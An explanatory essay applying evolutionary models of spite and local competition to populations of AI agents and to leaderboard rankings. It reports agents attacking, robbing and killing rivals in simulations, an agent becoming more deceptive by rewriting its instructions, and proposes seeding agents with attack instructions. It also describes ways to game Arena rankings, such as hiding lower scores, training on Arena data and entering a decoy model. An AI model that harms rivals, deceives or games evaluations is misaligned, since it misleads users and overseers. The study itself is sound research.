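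Patel and colleagues apply this to an old puzzle about animals that seem to defend more territory than they need. In Geoffrey Parker and Nancy Knowlton's 1980 model, each extra unit of territory lowers the owner's fertility by an amount a, and selection leads to a territory of 1/(aN) units, where N is the population size, so doubling the population halves the territory. Biologists had interpreted defending the extra territory as spite towards the excluded neighbours. Patel and colleagues get the same territory size but find that the owner always gains from expanding up to that size, because its offspring face less competition for space. If the offspring disperse fully, the territory stops growing when the owner's loss from the next unit would exactly equal its gain.

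Daniel Krupp disagreed with this way of classifying harm. He proposed in 2013 that biologists should go by the immediate effects alone, which would make oversized territories spiteful again. Hamilton classified harm more as Patel and colleagues do. Foster and colleagues list several harmful acts that he considered selfish rather than spiteful, including male bowerbirds wrecking the bowers that other males build to attract mates. The first corn earworm caterpillar in an ear of maize also eats every later arrival, even though there is enough food for two. Hamilton suggested that this habit evolved when ears of maize were smaller.

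True spite benefits copies of the actor's genes in other bodies. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is a lineage whose members share a prompt or weights. Suppose that Ash and Cedar run on the same prompt, and that this time Ash loses 12 clinics by attacking Birch, while Birch loses 30. Each of the four assistants then gets 10.5 of the 42 freed clinics. Ash has a net loss of 1.5 clinics and Cedar gains 10.5, so their shared prompt gains 9. If Ash had attacked one of the other three at random, it would have hit Cedar a third of the time, and the prompt would have lost 1 clinic on average. The attack therefore helps the prompt only if Ash can tell which rivals share it.

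Foster and colleagues describe red fire ant workers with a certain gene variant that kill queens without it. The workers are sterile, so they can't gain offspring from the killing, but the surviving queens carry the variant. In a simplified version where every individual either has the variant or lacks it, relatedness between killer and victim is −p/(1 − p), where p is the variant's share of the population. At a share of 0.2 it is −0.25, and at 0.8 it is −4. Harming individuals without the variant benefits the variant when h > c(1 − p)/p, where h is the victim's loss and c is the attacker's, regardless of population size. A lineage that had spread to half of a very large market would thus need to do only slightly more damage than it suffered.

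Later models suggest that spite doesn't always need an ability to recognise relatives. In *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, individuals damage their surroundings at a cost to themselves, harming whoever lives there after they die. This behaviour can evolve in local populations of 50 even though individuals don't choose their victims. Because individuals move only short distances, relatives stay near each other, and the harm can fall unevenly on them without anyone recognising anyone. In *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, selection even favours actors that lose more than their victims do, but only if the actor and an unrelated victim both stay where they are and the actor's neighbours are close kin. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) offers another explanation for costly harm, in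 which individuals' behaviour and their choice of whom to interact with evolve together.

None of these terms refers to motives, so a file format can harm a rival in either of the biologists' senses without anyone intending it. Psychologists also use "spite" to mean a wish to see others do badly, and *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* treats this as a separate subject.

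### When the contest is local

Hamilton thought selection would favour harming rivals only in tiny populations, because his calculation used the size of the whole population. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argued that the relevant number is how many individuals compete for the same places. That number can be small even in a species with millions of members, for example if they compete in groups of four.

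Local competition favours harm but works against help. A group of helpful animals produces more offspring, but this is an advantage only if the extra offspring can leave and take places elsewhere. If every group sends out the same number, helpers lose out to the less helpful members of their own group. A harmful animal reduces the number of offspring its group produces, but in that case the reduction does not matter, and the animal may still do better than the neighbours it has harmed. Gardner links the case where groups can send out extra offspring to hard selection between groups, and the case where they cannot to soft selection, using Wallace's terms in their group sense.

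Gardner measures an individual's fitness as its own success divided by the average success of its competitors, where a is the proportion of competitors in its own group. For a rare harming trait with small effects in a group of n unrelated competitors, harming is favoured when h > c(n/a − 1). This has the same form as the inequality with δ because the attacker gains no more from a place that goes to a stranger in another group than from one that vanishes. In a group of four, an attacker must do more than three times as much damage as it suffers when all competition is local (a = 1), and more than seven times as much when half of it is (a = 1/2).

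Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, tested the effect in bacteria. One strain made the toxin pyocin S2 and was immune to it, while the other strain was sensitive to it. Making the toxin slowed the producers' growth. Because the producers were immune, the toxin harmed only bacteria without the toxin gene, so the experiment tested targeted harm, which can count as spite.

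Each population occupied six tubes and began with equal numbers of the two strains. In half the treatments, every tube held a single strain, so the producers had no rivals within reach to poison. In the other half, every tube held both strains. The researchers also made competition either global or local. For global competition, they pooled the six tubes before picking the bacteria for the next round, which let fast-growing tubes contribute more. For local competition, they kept the tubes apart and gave each the same chance to contribute. They ran all four combinations for five transfers, with six replicates of each.

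Producers did better under local competition (F = 6.08, P < 0.015) and much better when they shared tubes with sensitive bacteria (F = 43.16, P < 0.0001). In these mixed tubes, they had the advantage under both local and global competition. When each tube held only one strain, the faster-growing sensitive strain took over every population under global competition, but the proportions didn't change significantly under local competition.

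The experiment is good evidence that the toxin benefits its producers when there are victims nearby, but weaker evidence that local competition makes harming rivals advantageous. The scale of competition tended to have a larger effect when each tube held only one strain, although the difference between the treatments was not statistically significant. The toxin had no victims in those tubes, so local competition can only have helped the producers by protecting them from the consequences of growing slowly.

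Starting with equal numbers also made a large effect of scale unlikely. In Inglis and colleagues' own model, with two founders per tube, the producers' prospects depend on the sign and size of

a(c + h)/2 + (1 − a)ph − c

where p is the producers' share of the whole population. If the toxin does ten times as much damage as it costs, this expression is 4.5c under local competition and 4c under global competition when p is one half. When p is 1 per cent, it is 4.5c under local competition and −0.9c under global competition. A rare harming trait would therefore be a much sharper test than the one the researchers ran, which they chose partly because equal numbers are easier to measure.

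### Doing better than the average rival

Economists and game theorists reached the same inequality without using relatedness. They used the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can displace once everyone uses it. In an infinite population, whether a newcomer can spread depends on its own payoff, because one individual can't noticeably change what everyone else gets. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that in a finite population a stable player also acts to lower its competitors' payoffs, and does so more when the population is smaller.

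According to *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Ireland, 2006), a newcomer can invade if its payoff is higher than the average payoff of all the others. If an attacker gives up c to reduce one rival's payoff by h, the average payoff of the other N − 1 falls by h/(N − 1). The attacker gains relative to that average when h/(N − 1) > c. In the first attack on Birch, Ash loses 6 clinics at first, while its three rivals lose an average of 10.

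Ireland uses the condition to work out what happens when firms imitate whichever competitor is doing best. A firm that raises its output pushes down the market price, which hurts its own profit and also its rivals'. If n firms share each market and imitate the best of N firms across all markets, the stable profit margin, as a share of the price, is

(N − n)/[εn(N − 1)]

where ε measures how strongly customers respond to price. With four firms per market and ε equal to 1, the margin is 25 per cent when there are a great many similar markets to learn from. It is about 14 per cent when there are two markets and zero when there is only one. The four firms in a single market end up selling at cost, because each gains on the others by expanding. This is harm to rivals that customers would welcome, which the other attacks in this section are not.

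Under this condition, oddly, a firm can count as the winner while losing money. Ireland gives an example with two markets of two firms each. Three firms follow the usual strategy and the fourth tries a new one, which loses it 1 and leaves its direct rival with a loss of 10. The two firms in the other market earn 2 each. The three firms following the usual strategy average −2, so the fourth counts as the winner. Ireland doubts that profitable firms would copy a bankrupt one and adds the requirement that a new strategy at least break even. With this requirement, firms in the market model expand only until profits reach zero if the unrestricted outcome would be a loss.

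Contests for a prize give similar results. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that players whose strategies are stable in a finite population enter more often and try harder than players who maximise their own payoff. Together, the players with stable strategies can spend more than the prize is worth. Population size also matters in the bargaining model of *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), where spite becomes rarer as the population grows if selection is strong.

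### Contests between two

Harmful behavior can spread even in an enormous population if survival depends on encounters between two individuals. In *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) start from the standard model of evolutionary games, in which a type spreads if its average payoff against everyone is higher than the population's average. They then let a share α of the outcome depend on the particular encounter, so that whoever does better in it tends to replace the other.

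If aᵢⱼ is the payoff to type i when it meets type j, their model behaves like the standard one with every payoff replaced by

aᵢⱼ − αaⱼᵢ

The second term is the opponent's payoff. A move that reduces the player's own payoff by c and the opponent's by h is therefore worthwhile when αh > c, or h > c/α. If α is 1, the harm must exceed c, just as in a population of two. If α is 0, harming the opponent brings no benefit.

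Morgan and Steiglitz use the example of the Hawk–Dove game, in which two players compete for something worth V. Two Doves share it and get V/2 each. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight at a total cost of C, which leaves each with (V − C)/2 on average. The simulations had 1,000 players, with V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, so two Hawks lose 0.1 each. For values of α up to 0.2, the predicted share of Hawks is (V/C)(1 + α)/(1 − α), and the simulations settled on the predicted numbers.

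Morgan and Steiglitz don't give the average payoffs, but these follow from the game. Each encounter is worth V to the pair, minus C if both are Hawks. If x is the share of Hawks, the average payoff per player is V/2 − Cx²/2.

| α | Hawks out of 1,000 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 815 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.1 |

In a population of only Doves, each would get 0.2. When α is 0, Hawks stop spreading at 667 because beyond that point Doves do better on average by avoiding fights. But when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk still gets 0.4 and the Dove gets 0. If that encounter helps to decide which of them is replaced, Hawks keep spreading. When everyone else is a Hawk, playing Hawk instead of Dove lowers a player's own payoff by 0.1 and its opponent's by 0.5. The opponent loses five times as much, so an α of 0.2 is just enough to eliminate the Doves.

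Morgan and Steiglitz call this spite because the Hawks' payoffs fall. Under Patel and colleagues' definition, it is selfish harm, because a Hawk that displaces a Dove leaves more successors. Morgan and Steiglitz also expect α to be small in nature, where an animal's fate rarely depends on a single encounter. They set its value themselves, whereas *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) examines the degree of spite that selection would favour in a given game. A developer of AI systems can also choose the value, for example setting α to 1 by running agents in pairs and always replacing the loser with a copy of the winner.

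The Hawks' larger share in the table also means more Hawks, but only because the simulation keeps 1,000 players whatever they earn. If payoffs determined the size of the next generation, Hawks could rise to 100 per cent of a shrinking population. The developer in the example would see the same number of agents after every round and could miss a decline in earnings unless it also recorded what each agent earned.

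## What experiments with populations of language-model agents show

In experiments, selection has changed how language-model agents behave within a few dozen rounds, but no experiment has yet tested whether fixed places make agents more likely to harm each other. The relevant experiments are those in which agents keep, lose or pass on their places according to how well they do. That excludes *Evolving Deception* (2026), in which agents bidding for contracts became more deceptive by rewriting their own instructions. The experimenters weren't testing Wallace's distinction, so the classifications below are inferred from the rules they used.

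### A market of twenty agents

The clearest demonstration of selection comes from *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026). In each of 25 rounds, they gave twenty agents the same arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

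In one market, the researchers fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, they ignored errors and charged 1 unit for each token of output. Agents left the market when their balance fell below zero. To fill each vacancy, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a new agent. In a neutral condition, they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each condition ten times.

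| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 |

The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), but ten runs are too few to rule out a drift towards longer and more accurate answers. Some of the rise to 94 per cent may therefore come from the way the model rewrites prompts. Selection probably added to it, since final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral condition (p = 0.041). The fall to 10 per cent is better evidence of selection because it goes against any such drift. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every final agent descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral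 condition, although about two agents per round left in both conditions.

Bankruptcy in this market is hard selection. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, regardless of how well the other nineteen did. Copying is soft selection, because a prompt spread only if it was among the five most profitable, and every vacant place went to a copy of another agent's prompt. At the final average of 160 tokens per answer, an agent still lost 60 units a round and would have lasted only 17 rounds, but the population stayed at twenty because the researchers refilled every vacant place.

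Under these rules, an agent in the top five would gain a fifth of a copy, on average, from bankrupting a rival. But the agents had no way to do this, because they couldn't trade, communicate or interfere with each other's work. They also didn't know the payment rules or how well they were doing. The study therefore can't show whether harming rivals would have spread. It also doesn't compare hard with soft selection, and cheap prompts would have spread under either.

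### Traits that spread together

Accuracy collapsed even though the agents were not charged for accuracy itself. A model is more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" saved money by suppressing the steps, and this lowered accuracy. Biologists call characteristics that change together for such a reason correlated traits.

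Across the 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from selection. Pilgrim and colleagues chose these traits because the connection between them was already well known. With other traits, developers may not know which ones go together until selection has changed them.

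A trait that harms rivals could spread in the same way, even under purely hard selection. Suppose a prompt saves tokens by making an agent skip its checks, including one that would have stopped it from overwriting a rival's files. If saving tokens helps the agent survive, the prompt will spread whether or not anyone benefits from the rival's loss. An increase in harm therefore doesn't by itself show that agents are competing for a fixed number of places.

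### When agents can attack each other

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put sixteen Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a grid where they could gather food, trade or attack each other. The title refers to a finding in psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. In the main set of games, each agent used up between 2 and 7 units of food every turn, depending on the game, and died if it ran out. An attack used up a unit of a second currency. The rules list no reward for attacking, so an attacker could gain only from having fewer competitors for food.

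Attacks made up 9.5 to 14.6 per cent of actions in these survival games. There were none in a different game, where food was easy to get and agents could reproduce. Eight agents could propose to reproduce, and another eight could accept or refuse. Seven of the 19 agents in this game (the original 16 and three offspring) died within its 40 turns, although Pasichnyk describes it as a setting in which all the agents survive but only some reproduce.

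In the second game, no agent attacked a competitor, although opportunities to reproduce were limited there too. There were only eight possible partners to propose to, and each needed 12 units of food per offspring. A limit on places evidently isn't enough to make agents attack.

It is less clear that attacking would have benefited the attacker. Only three of the 17 attempts to reproduce succeeded. If the other 14 failed because the partners refused or lacked the currency, removing a rival would have gained the attacker nothing, and δ would have been close to 0. Attacks also used up currency that agents needed to reproduce.

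The comparison relies on a single game, which had a smaller grid, fewer turns and additional actions. The number of attacks varied widely even between survival games. Agents made 10, 22, 58, 76 and 85 attacks in five games with a food cost of 2 and the same number of resource sites, though some of these games used an earlier version of the software. One game without attacks is therefore weak evidence that the chance to reproduce explains the difference.

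The difference in attacks shows how Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to two situations, but neither kind of game shows selection for or against attacking. No agent reproduced in the survival games. In the other game, offspring inherited physical attributes such as strength and speed, but every agent used the same model and inherited no strategy. Three births would also have been too few for much evolution.

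Scarce food also didn't fix the number of places. In the main set of games, the food sites together produced 24 units a turn, enough to feed twelve agents at 2 units each. Only three or four agents were still alive after 60 turns, so most of the places the food could have supported were empty.

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the experiment needed, because its agents passed on their dispositions to their offspring. It simulated a small society of hunter-gatherers, starting each run with two agents of each of four types. Selfish agents cared only about their own survival and reproduction, and kin-focused agents also cared about their families. Reciprocal agents helped those who helped others, and universal agents helped everyone. Agents could share food, hunt together, rob each other or fight, and fighting harmed the victim but gave the attacker nothing.

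Selfish agents survived to the end in a quarter of runs both when food was plentiful (two of eight) and when the researchers halved the supply (one of four). Scarcity did lead to some killing. In the second step of one run, a selfish agent began attacking the only other selfish agent, reasoning that an agent of its own type was its most dangerous competitor. Other agents later killed both before either had reproduced. The attack had weakened the only other carrier of the attacker's inherited type and benefited the agents that weren't involved.

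Other types killed too. A reciprocal agent had proposed eliminating both selfish agents, and a kin-focused agent helped carry this out. Reciprocal agents survived in three of the four runs with scarce food, while kin-focused agents survived in none. Since the types also differed in how they shared food, these results can't show how much the killing helped. Halving the food changed how many agents could live, but it didn't guarantee that another agent would take each vacant place, and in one of the four runs the whole population died out.

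### Fixed places without direct attacks

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give an early example of selection for a strictly fixed number of places. Twelve agents took turns giving away resources, and each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The agents were ranked by wealth, and they knew that the top six would go on to the next generation. Six new agents then wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

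Over ten generations, average resources rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell slightly among GPT-4o agents. Cooperation can therefore increase even when only half the agents survive. But the experiment had no neutral condition, and new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from. The increase may come from how Claude writes strategies rather than from selection. Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral condition to check for this possibility.

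In a second version, a donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Agents using Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 14.29 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.06 per cent for Claude. Among twelve competitors, harming a rival generally helps an agent only if it destroys more than eleven times what it spends. When survival depends on rank, less damage can be enough near the cutoff, because an agent in seventh place survives if it pushes the sixth below it. The overall rates don't distinguish such attacks from punishment of ungenerous agents. The Gemini agents' average resources fell sharply, but six of them still survived each generation.

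In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models and simple programs play the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They divided 24 places among the competitors according to their relative scores. In a tournament where most matches ended after one move, Google's Gemini model went from two copies to 16, and OpenAI's model went from two to none.

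The gap between the two models' scores was probably much larger while they were competing than the difference between their overall averages, which were 2.207 and 2.171 points per move. OpenAI's model was gone after two of the five phases. Gemini's average included three more phases in which most of its opponents also tended to defect, which kept its score down. The outcome is therefore probably a less extreme effect of relative scoring than the almost equal averages make it look. The researchers also ran the tournament only once.

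In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated a similar competition 500 times for each set of conditions. Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents shared twelve places, and copies of some agents replaced others until one type held all twelve. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the strategies from a standard prompt and each type started with four places, the aggressive agents took over in 2 per cent of runs, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance.

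The payoffs explain why fixed places didn't help the aggressive agents. Against a cooperative opponent, an aggressive agent averaged 1.89 points per move, whereas a cooperative agent would have averaged 2.98. The opponent's score also fell from 2.98 to 1.89. Both agents therefore lost about 1.09 points per move, but among twelve competitors, the aggressor needed its opponent to lose eleven times as much as it did.

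Aggressive agents did better when they started with eight of the twelve places and random errors reversed a tenth of all moves. Across four models and three prompt styles, they took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. With random copying they would have taken over in 67 per cent of runs, and they exceeded that in only three of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, so they won mainly because of their initial majority.

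The largest of these studies, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that had either selfish or collective instructions. The assistants played three games involving shared benefits or a shared resource. Each user then compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and type of instruction if that user had done better. Selection was gentle, since even a user with the worst possible score would copy one with the best possible score only 73 per cent of the time.

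Group size made a large difference after 2,000 generations. Depending on the game, 18 to 56 per cent of users had collective instructions when assistants played in groups of four, compared with 9 to 19 per cent in groups of 64. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff to the best, the small groups scored 57–91 per cent and the large ones 4–23 per cent.

The fixed number of places can't explain this difference, because the population was 512 in both cases. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, whom other users then copy because of their high scores. In the group sense of Wallace's terms, this is hard selection, because successful groups contribute more to the next generation.

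The gain from selfishness also grows with group size. In one of the games, each contributor gives up 1 point, and the group receives 2 points to split equally. A player in a group of four who stops contributing gains 0.5 points, and the others lose 1.5 in total. In a group of 64, the player gains 0.97 points and the others lose 1.97. Because the player gains immediately, this behaviour could spread even if rivals' losses opened no places.

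### The missing experiment

| Study | What happens to a lost place | Selection | Can agents harm each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A copy of a top-five agent takes it | Hard for survival, soft for copying | No |
| Pasichnyk, survival games | It stays empty | No inheritance | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | It stays empty unless a survivor reproduces | Between hard and soft | Yes |
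| Vallinder and Hughes | A new agent takes it after reading survivors' strategies | Soft | Yes, in one version |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | A copy of a higher scorer takes it | Soft | By defecting |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | A copy of another agent takes it | Soft | By defecting |
| Willis and colleagues | The user switches to another user's set-up | Soft | By not contributing or by overusing a resource |

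None of these studies runs the same game with and without fixed places, but a fairly simple experiment could. Several hundred agents would play in random groups of four, and each agent would earn 10 points a round from its tasks. An agent could also give up 1 point to destroy some of a rival's points.

With open places, each agent would leave one copy for every 10 points it held, regardless of the other agents' points, with a lottery to settle fractions. With fixed places, each group would leave exactly four copies, divided in proportion to its members' points. If no agent attacked, each would leave one copy on average under both rules. The next table shows what happens to a single attacker in a group.

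| Points destroyed | Attacker's copies, open places | Attacker's copies, fixed places |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 1.09 |

Attacking should therefore spread only when places are fixed and an attack destroys more than 3 points. The experiment needs many groups because an attacker's share of a single group can rise under either rule, as Ash's market share did.

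The researchers could start with prompts that were identical except for an instruction to attack. If the agents didn't know the copying rule, the researchers could score the same games under both rules. This would also show how many points agents actually lose by attacking, which might be more than 1 if attacking distracted them from their tasks.

They could then let the prompts mutate over 25 rounds, with separate populations under each rule. A tenth of the agents should start with the instruction to attack, since a model may rarely write that instruction unprompted. A neutral condition with random copying would reveal any bias in the rewriting. The agents should also have a decoy action that loses them 1 point and has no other effect. If decoy use rose along with attacks, selection might be favouring prompts that make agents more active in general. Agents in one run share ancestors, so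 each run should count as a single result, as it did for Pilgrim and colleagues.

Another version could tell the agents which rule was in force. Comparing it with the first version, in which agents are not told, would separate the effects of selection from those of the model's own reasoning about rivals, which may explain the attacks in the survival games. If attacks that destroy 6 points spread among uninformed agents only when places were fixed, the fixed places would be the likely cause. If they spread under both rules, a correlated trait or a bias in how the model rewrites prompts would be a better explanation.

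## Top positions on leaderboards

If the top model on a leaderboard withdraws, the model in second place moves up, so δ for first place is always 1. The score behind the ranking can still be absolute. The share of coding tasks a model solves doesn't depend on other models, but a rating based on votes between pairs of models does.

The Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines absolute and relative scores. The fifth version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, consists of nine tests. Most count how much a model gets right, but AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15 per cent of the index, rates models relative to one another. Rivals also affect the physics test, because it leaves out 30 questions that seven leading models solved in every attempt, so a model gets no credit for being able to answer them.

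### From votes to ratings

On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the operators first turned these votes into ratings with the Elo system, which comes from chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

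1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose Ash has a rating of 1,500 and Birch has 1,600. The formula gives Ash a 36 per cent chance of beating Birch. If Ash wins, and the system multiplies the difference between the actual and predicted results by 32, Ash gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, and Birch loses the same number. The gap between them shrinks from 100 points to about 59. If Ash had instead beaten Cedar, also on 1,600, Ash would have gained just as much, but Birch would have lost nothing and the gap would be about 80. Winning a vote against the closest rival therefore narrows the gap to that rival by twice as much as winning one against another system with the same rating.

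The operators later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same kind of formula but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. Small differences in how often a model wins can produce large differences in rank. In the week to 15 November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena with 1,526 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,522. A four-point lead means winning 50.6 per cent of votes between the two. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 24th place with 1,485, still had an expected win rate of 44 per cent against the leader.

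Bradley–Terry ratings rest on the assumption that a single scale can describe every model's strength. If that were true and the operators chose pairs fairly, adding or removing a model would not systematically change the gaps between the others. But voters may like a model's style against some opponents and not against others. Suppose each pair among the models Ash, Birch and Cedar gets 100 votes. Birch beats Ash by 52 to 48, Ash beats Cedar by 70 to 30, and Birch beats Cedar by 55 to 45. With all three on the leaderboard, Ash has 118 wins to Birch's 107 and a rating about 26 points higher. If the operators remove Cedar, only the votes between Ash and Birch remain, and Birch leads by 14 points. Ash's vendor could therefore win first place by entering Cedar as a second, weaker model, without improving Ash.

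Removals are common. Singh and colleagues found that the operators had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to voters but had officially listed only 47 as retired. New models can also shift relative ratings, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it anchors its own ratings to reduce this effect.

### What first place brings

A rank exerts selection only if it brings a system users, money or copies. Recent leaders of the Intelligence Index have held first place too briefly to gain much of any of these. On 3 September 2026, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) ranked Google's best model tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points when the new version of the index came out on 27 October. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first with 59. By 11 November, Anthropic led again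 with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

Changing the tests can also change how models rank. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 at the end of September. Under the new tests, Astra scored 57 and Argon scored 50. Six models led at least one of the nine tests, so which model comes first overall depends partly on how Artificial Analysis weights the tests.

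Users can't always switch to the top-ranked model. When Carbon took first place, Google had opened it only to selected users. Fable 5.2 was available but expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models for intelligence and most expensive of 73, at $26.54 and about 44 minutes per test task. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, concludes that it suits overnight work and that developers should send it only the tasks that cheaper models can't do. Customers who use several models in this way have little reason to move everything to whichever ranks first. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and Opus 5.5 scored 58, but Sol cost about an eighth as much.

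AI companies seem to care about the ranking. According to Willison's weblog, Google put the index score in the "Quality" row of a slide comparing its Gemini 4 models. When a Meta model overtook all of Google's in September, Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?" This is evidence that companies find a rank useful for publicity, but not that customers act on it.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much rank alone changes adoption. Usage often jumps when a company releases a new model, as Fradkin found on OpenRouter, but a release changes the quality, price and publicity as well as the rank. Cases where the rank changed but the model didn't would be better evidence. The new tests of 27 October provided one, but Carbon came out the next day, and Argon was still open only to selected users. Near-ties on Arena are more promising, because when four points separate two models,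 chance largely decides which one appears first. If, over many such pairs, the model listed first gained more users afterwards, the rank would be the likely reason.

Leaderboards can also affect selection among versions of a model within a company, before any customer sees them. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer often finishes training with several candidate versions, each better at different tasks. A clear lead on a leaderboard like Arena can lead the developer to release one version over the others, even if customers ignore the ranking.

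### Testing many variants and publishing one

Singh and colleagues studied two million Arena votes and found that the operators let some developers test unnamed variants of their models on the public and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants on the main board before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Meta tested 43 in total, counting those on a separate board for image tasks. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

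To see how much this could help, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error in both pairs were around 20 points or more, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary luck. A developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that luck by publishing only the higher one.

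The benefit of publishing only the best score grows with the number of entries. Suppose chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what the margins of error imply, and that all of a developer's variants are equally good. The best of two will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. If Birch is really 10 points better than Ash and each enters once, Ash has a 24 per cent chance of finishing ahead. If Ash's developer enters ten identical copies and publishes the best score, the chance rises to 68 per cent.

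This advantage would fade if the board discarded the private votes and collected new ones after release. A developer would still gain by picking the variant that voters like most, because there are real differences between variants. The size of the combined gain is unclear from the simulations by Singh and colleagues, who report about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

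Frequent testing also gives developers data. Google's models had received an estimated 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 per cent. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from nothing to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. A model can therefore be trained to do better on a particular leaderboard without becoming much better in general.

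Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and had complained about its treatment before the study began. The operators rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit more variants. Equal access would help smaller developers, but luck would still affect the rankings because every developer would have a reason to enter many variants. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. According to IT之家, by November 2026 Arena listed new models only after they had collected enough votes, and scores within the margin of error counted as ties. Treating a 17-point gap as a tie removes much of the benefit of a lucky score, if readers and buyers pay attention to the ties.

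### When stronger selection slows progress

Luck does more damage if developers build each new generation from the winners of the last. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) models this in a biological population. Each offspring inherits its parent's quality with a small random change. Its performance is its quality plus luck, and it doesn't pass on the luck. The K best performers out of N offspring survive to reproduce, so this is soft selection by rank.

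Keeping fewer offspring speeds up improvement up to a point, then slows it down. An offspring of exceptional quality usually has only average luck. If the cutoff is high enough, only very lucky individuals pass it, and the population loses its best members in every generation. Talyigás and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

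They derive the best value of K for very large populations. If luck varies m times as much as the inherited changes, and m is a whole number, their formula simplifies to

K = N^((m − 1)/(m + 1))

| Luck compared with inherited changes | Best number to keep out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 times as large | about 22 |
| 3 times as large | 100 |
| 5 times as large | about 460 |

When luck varies less than the inherited changes, the problem disappears and keeping only a handful works best. The formula is only a rough guide even for 10,000 individuals, because simulated populations approach it very slowly. AI developers choose among dozens of variants rather than thousands, and they look at more than one test. But a company that always built its next model from whichever variant came first in a noisy vote would be selecting as strongly as possible, with K equal to 1. It could reduce the effect of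 luck by collecting more votes, or it could build on several of the top variants.

### Training models to win over an audience

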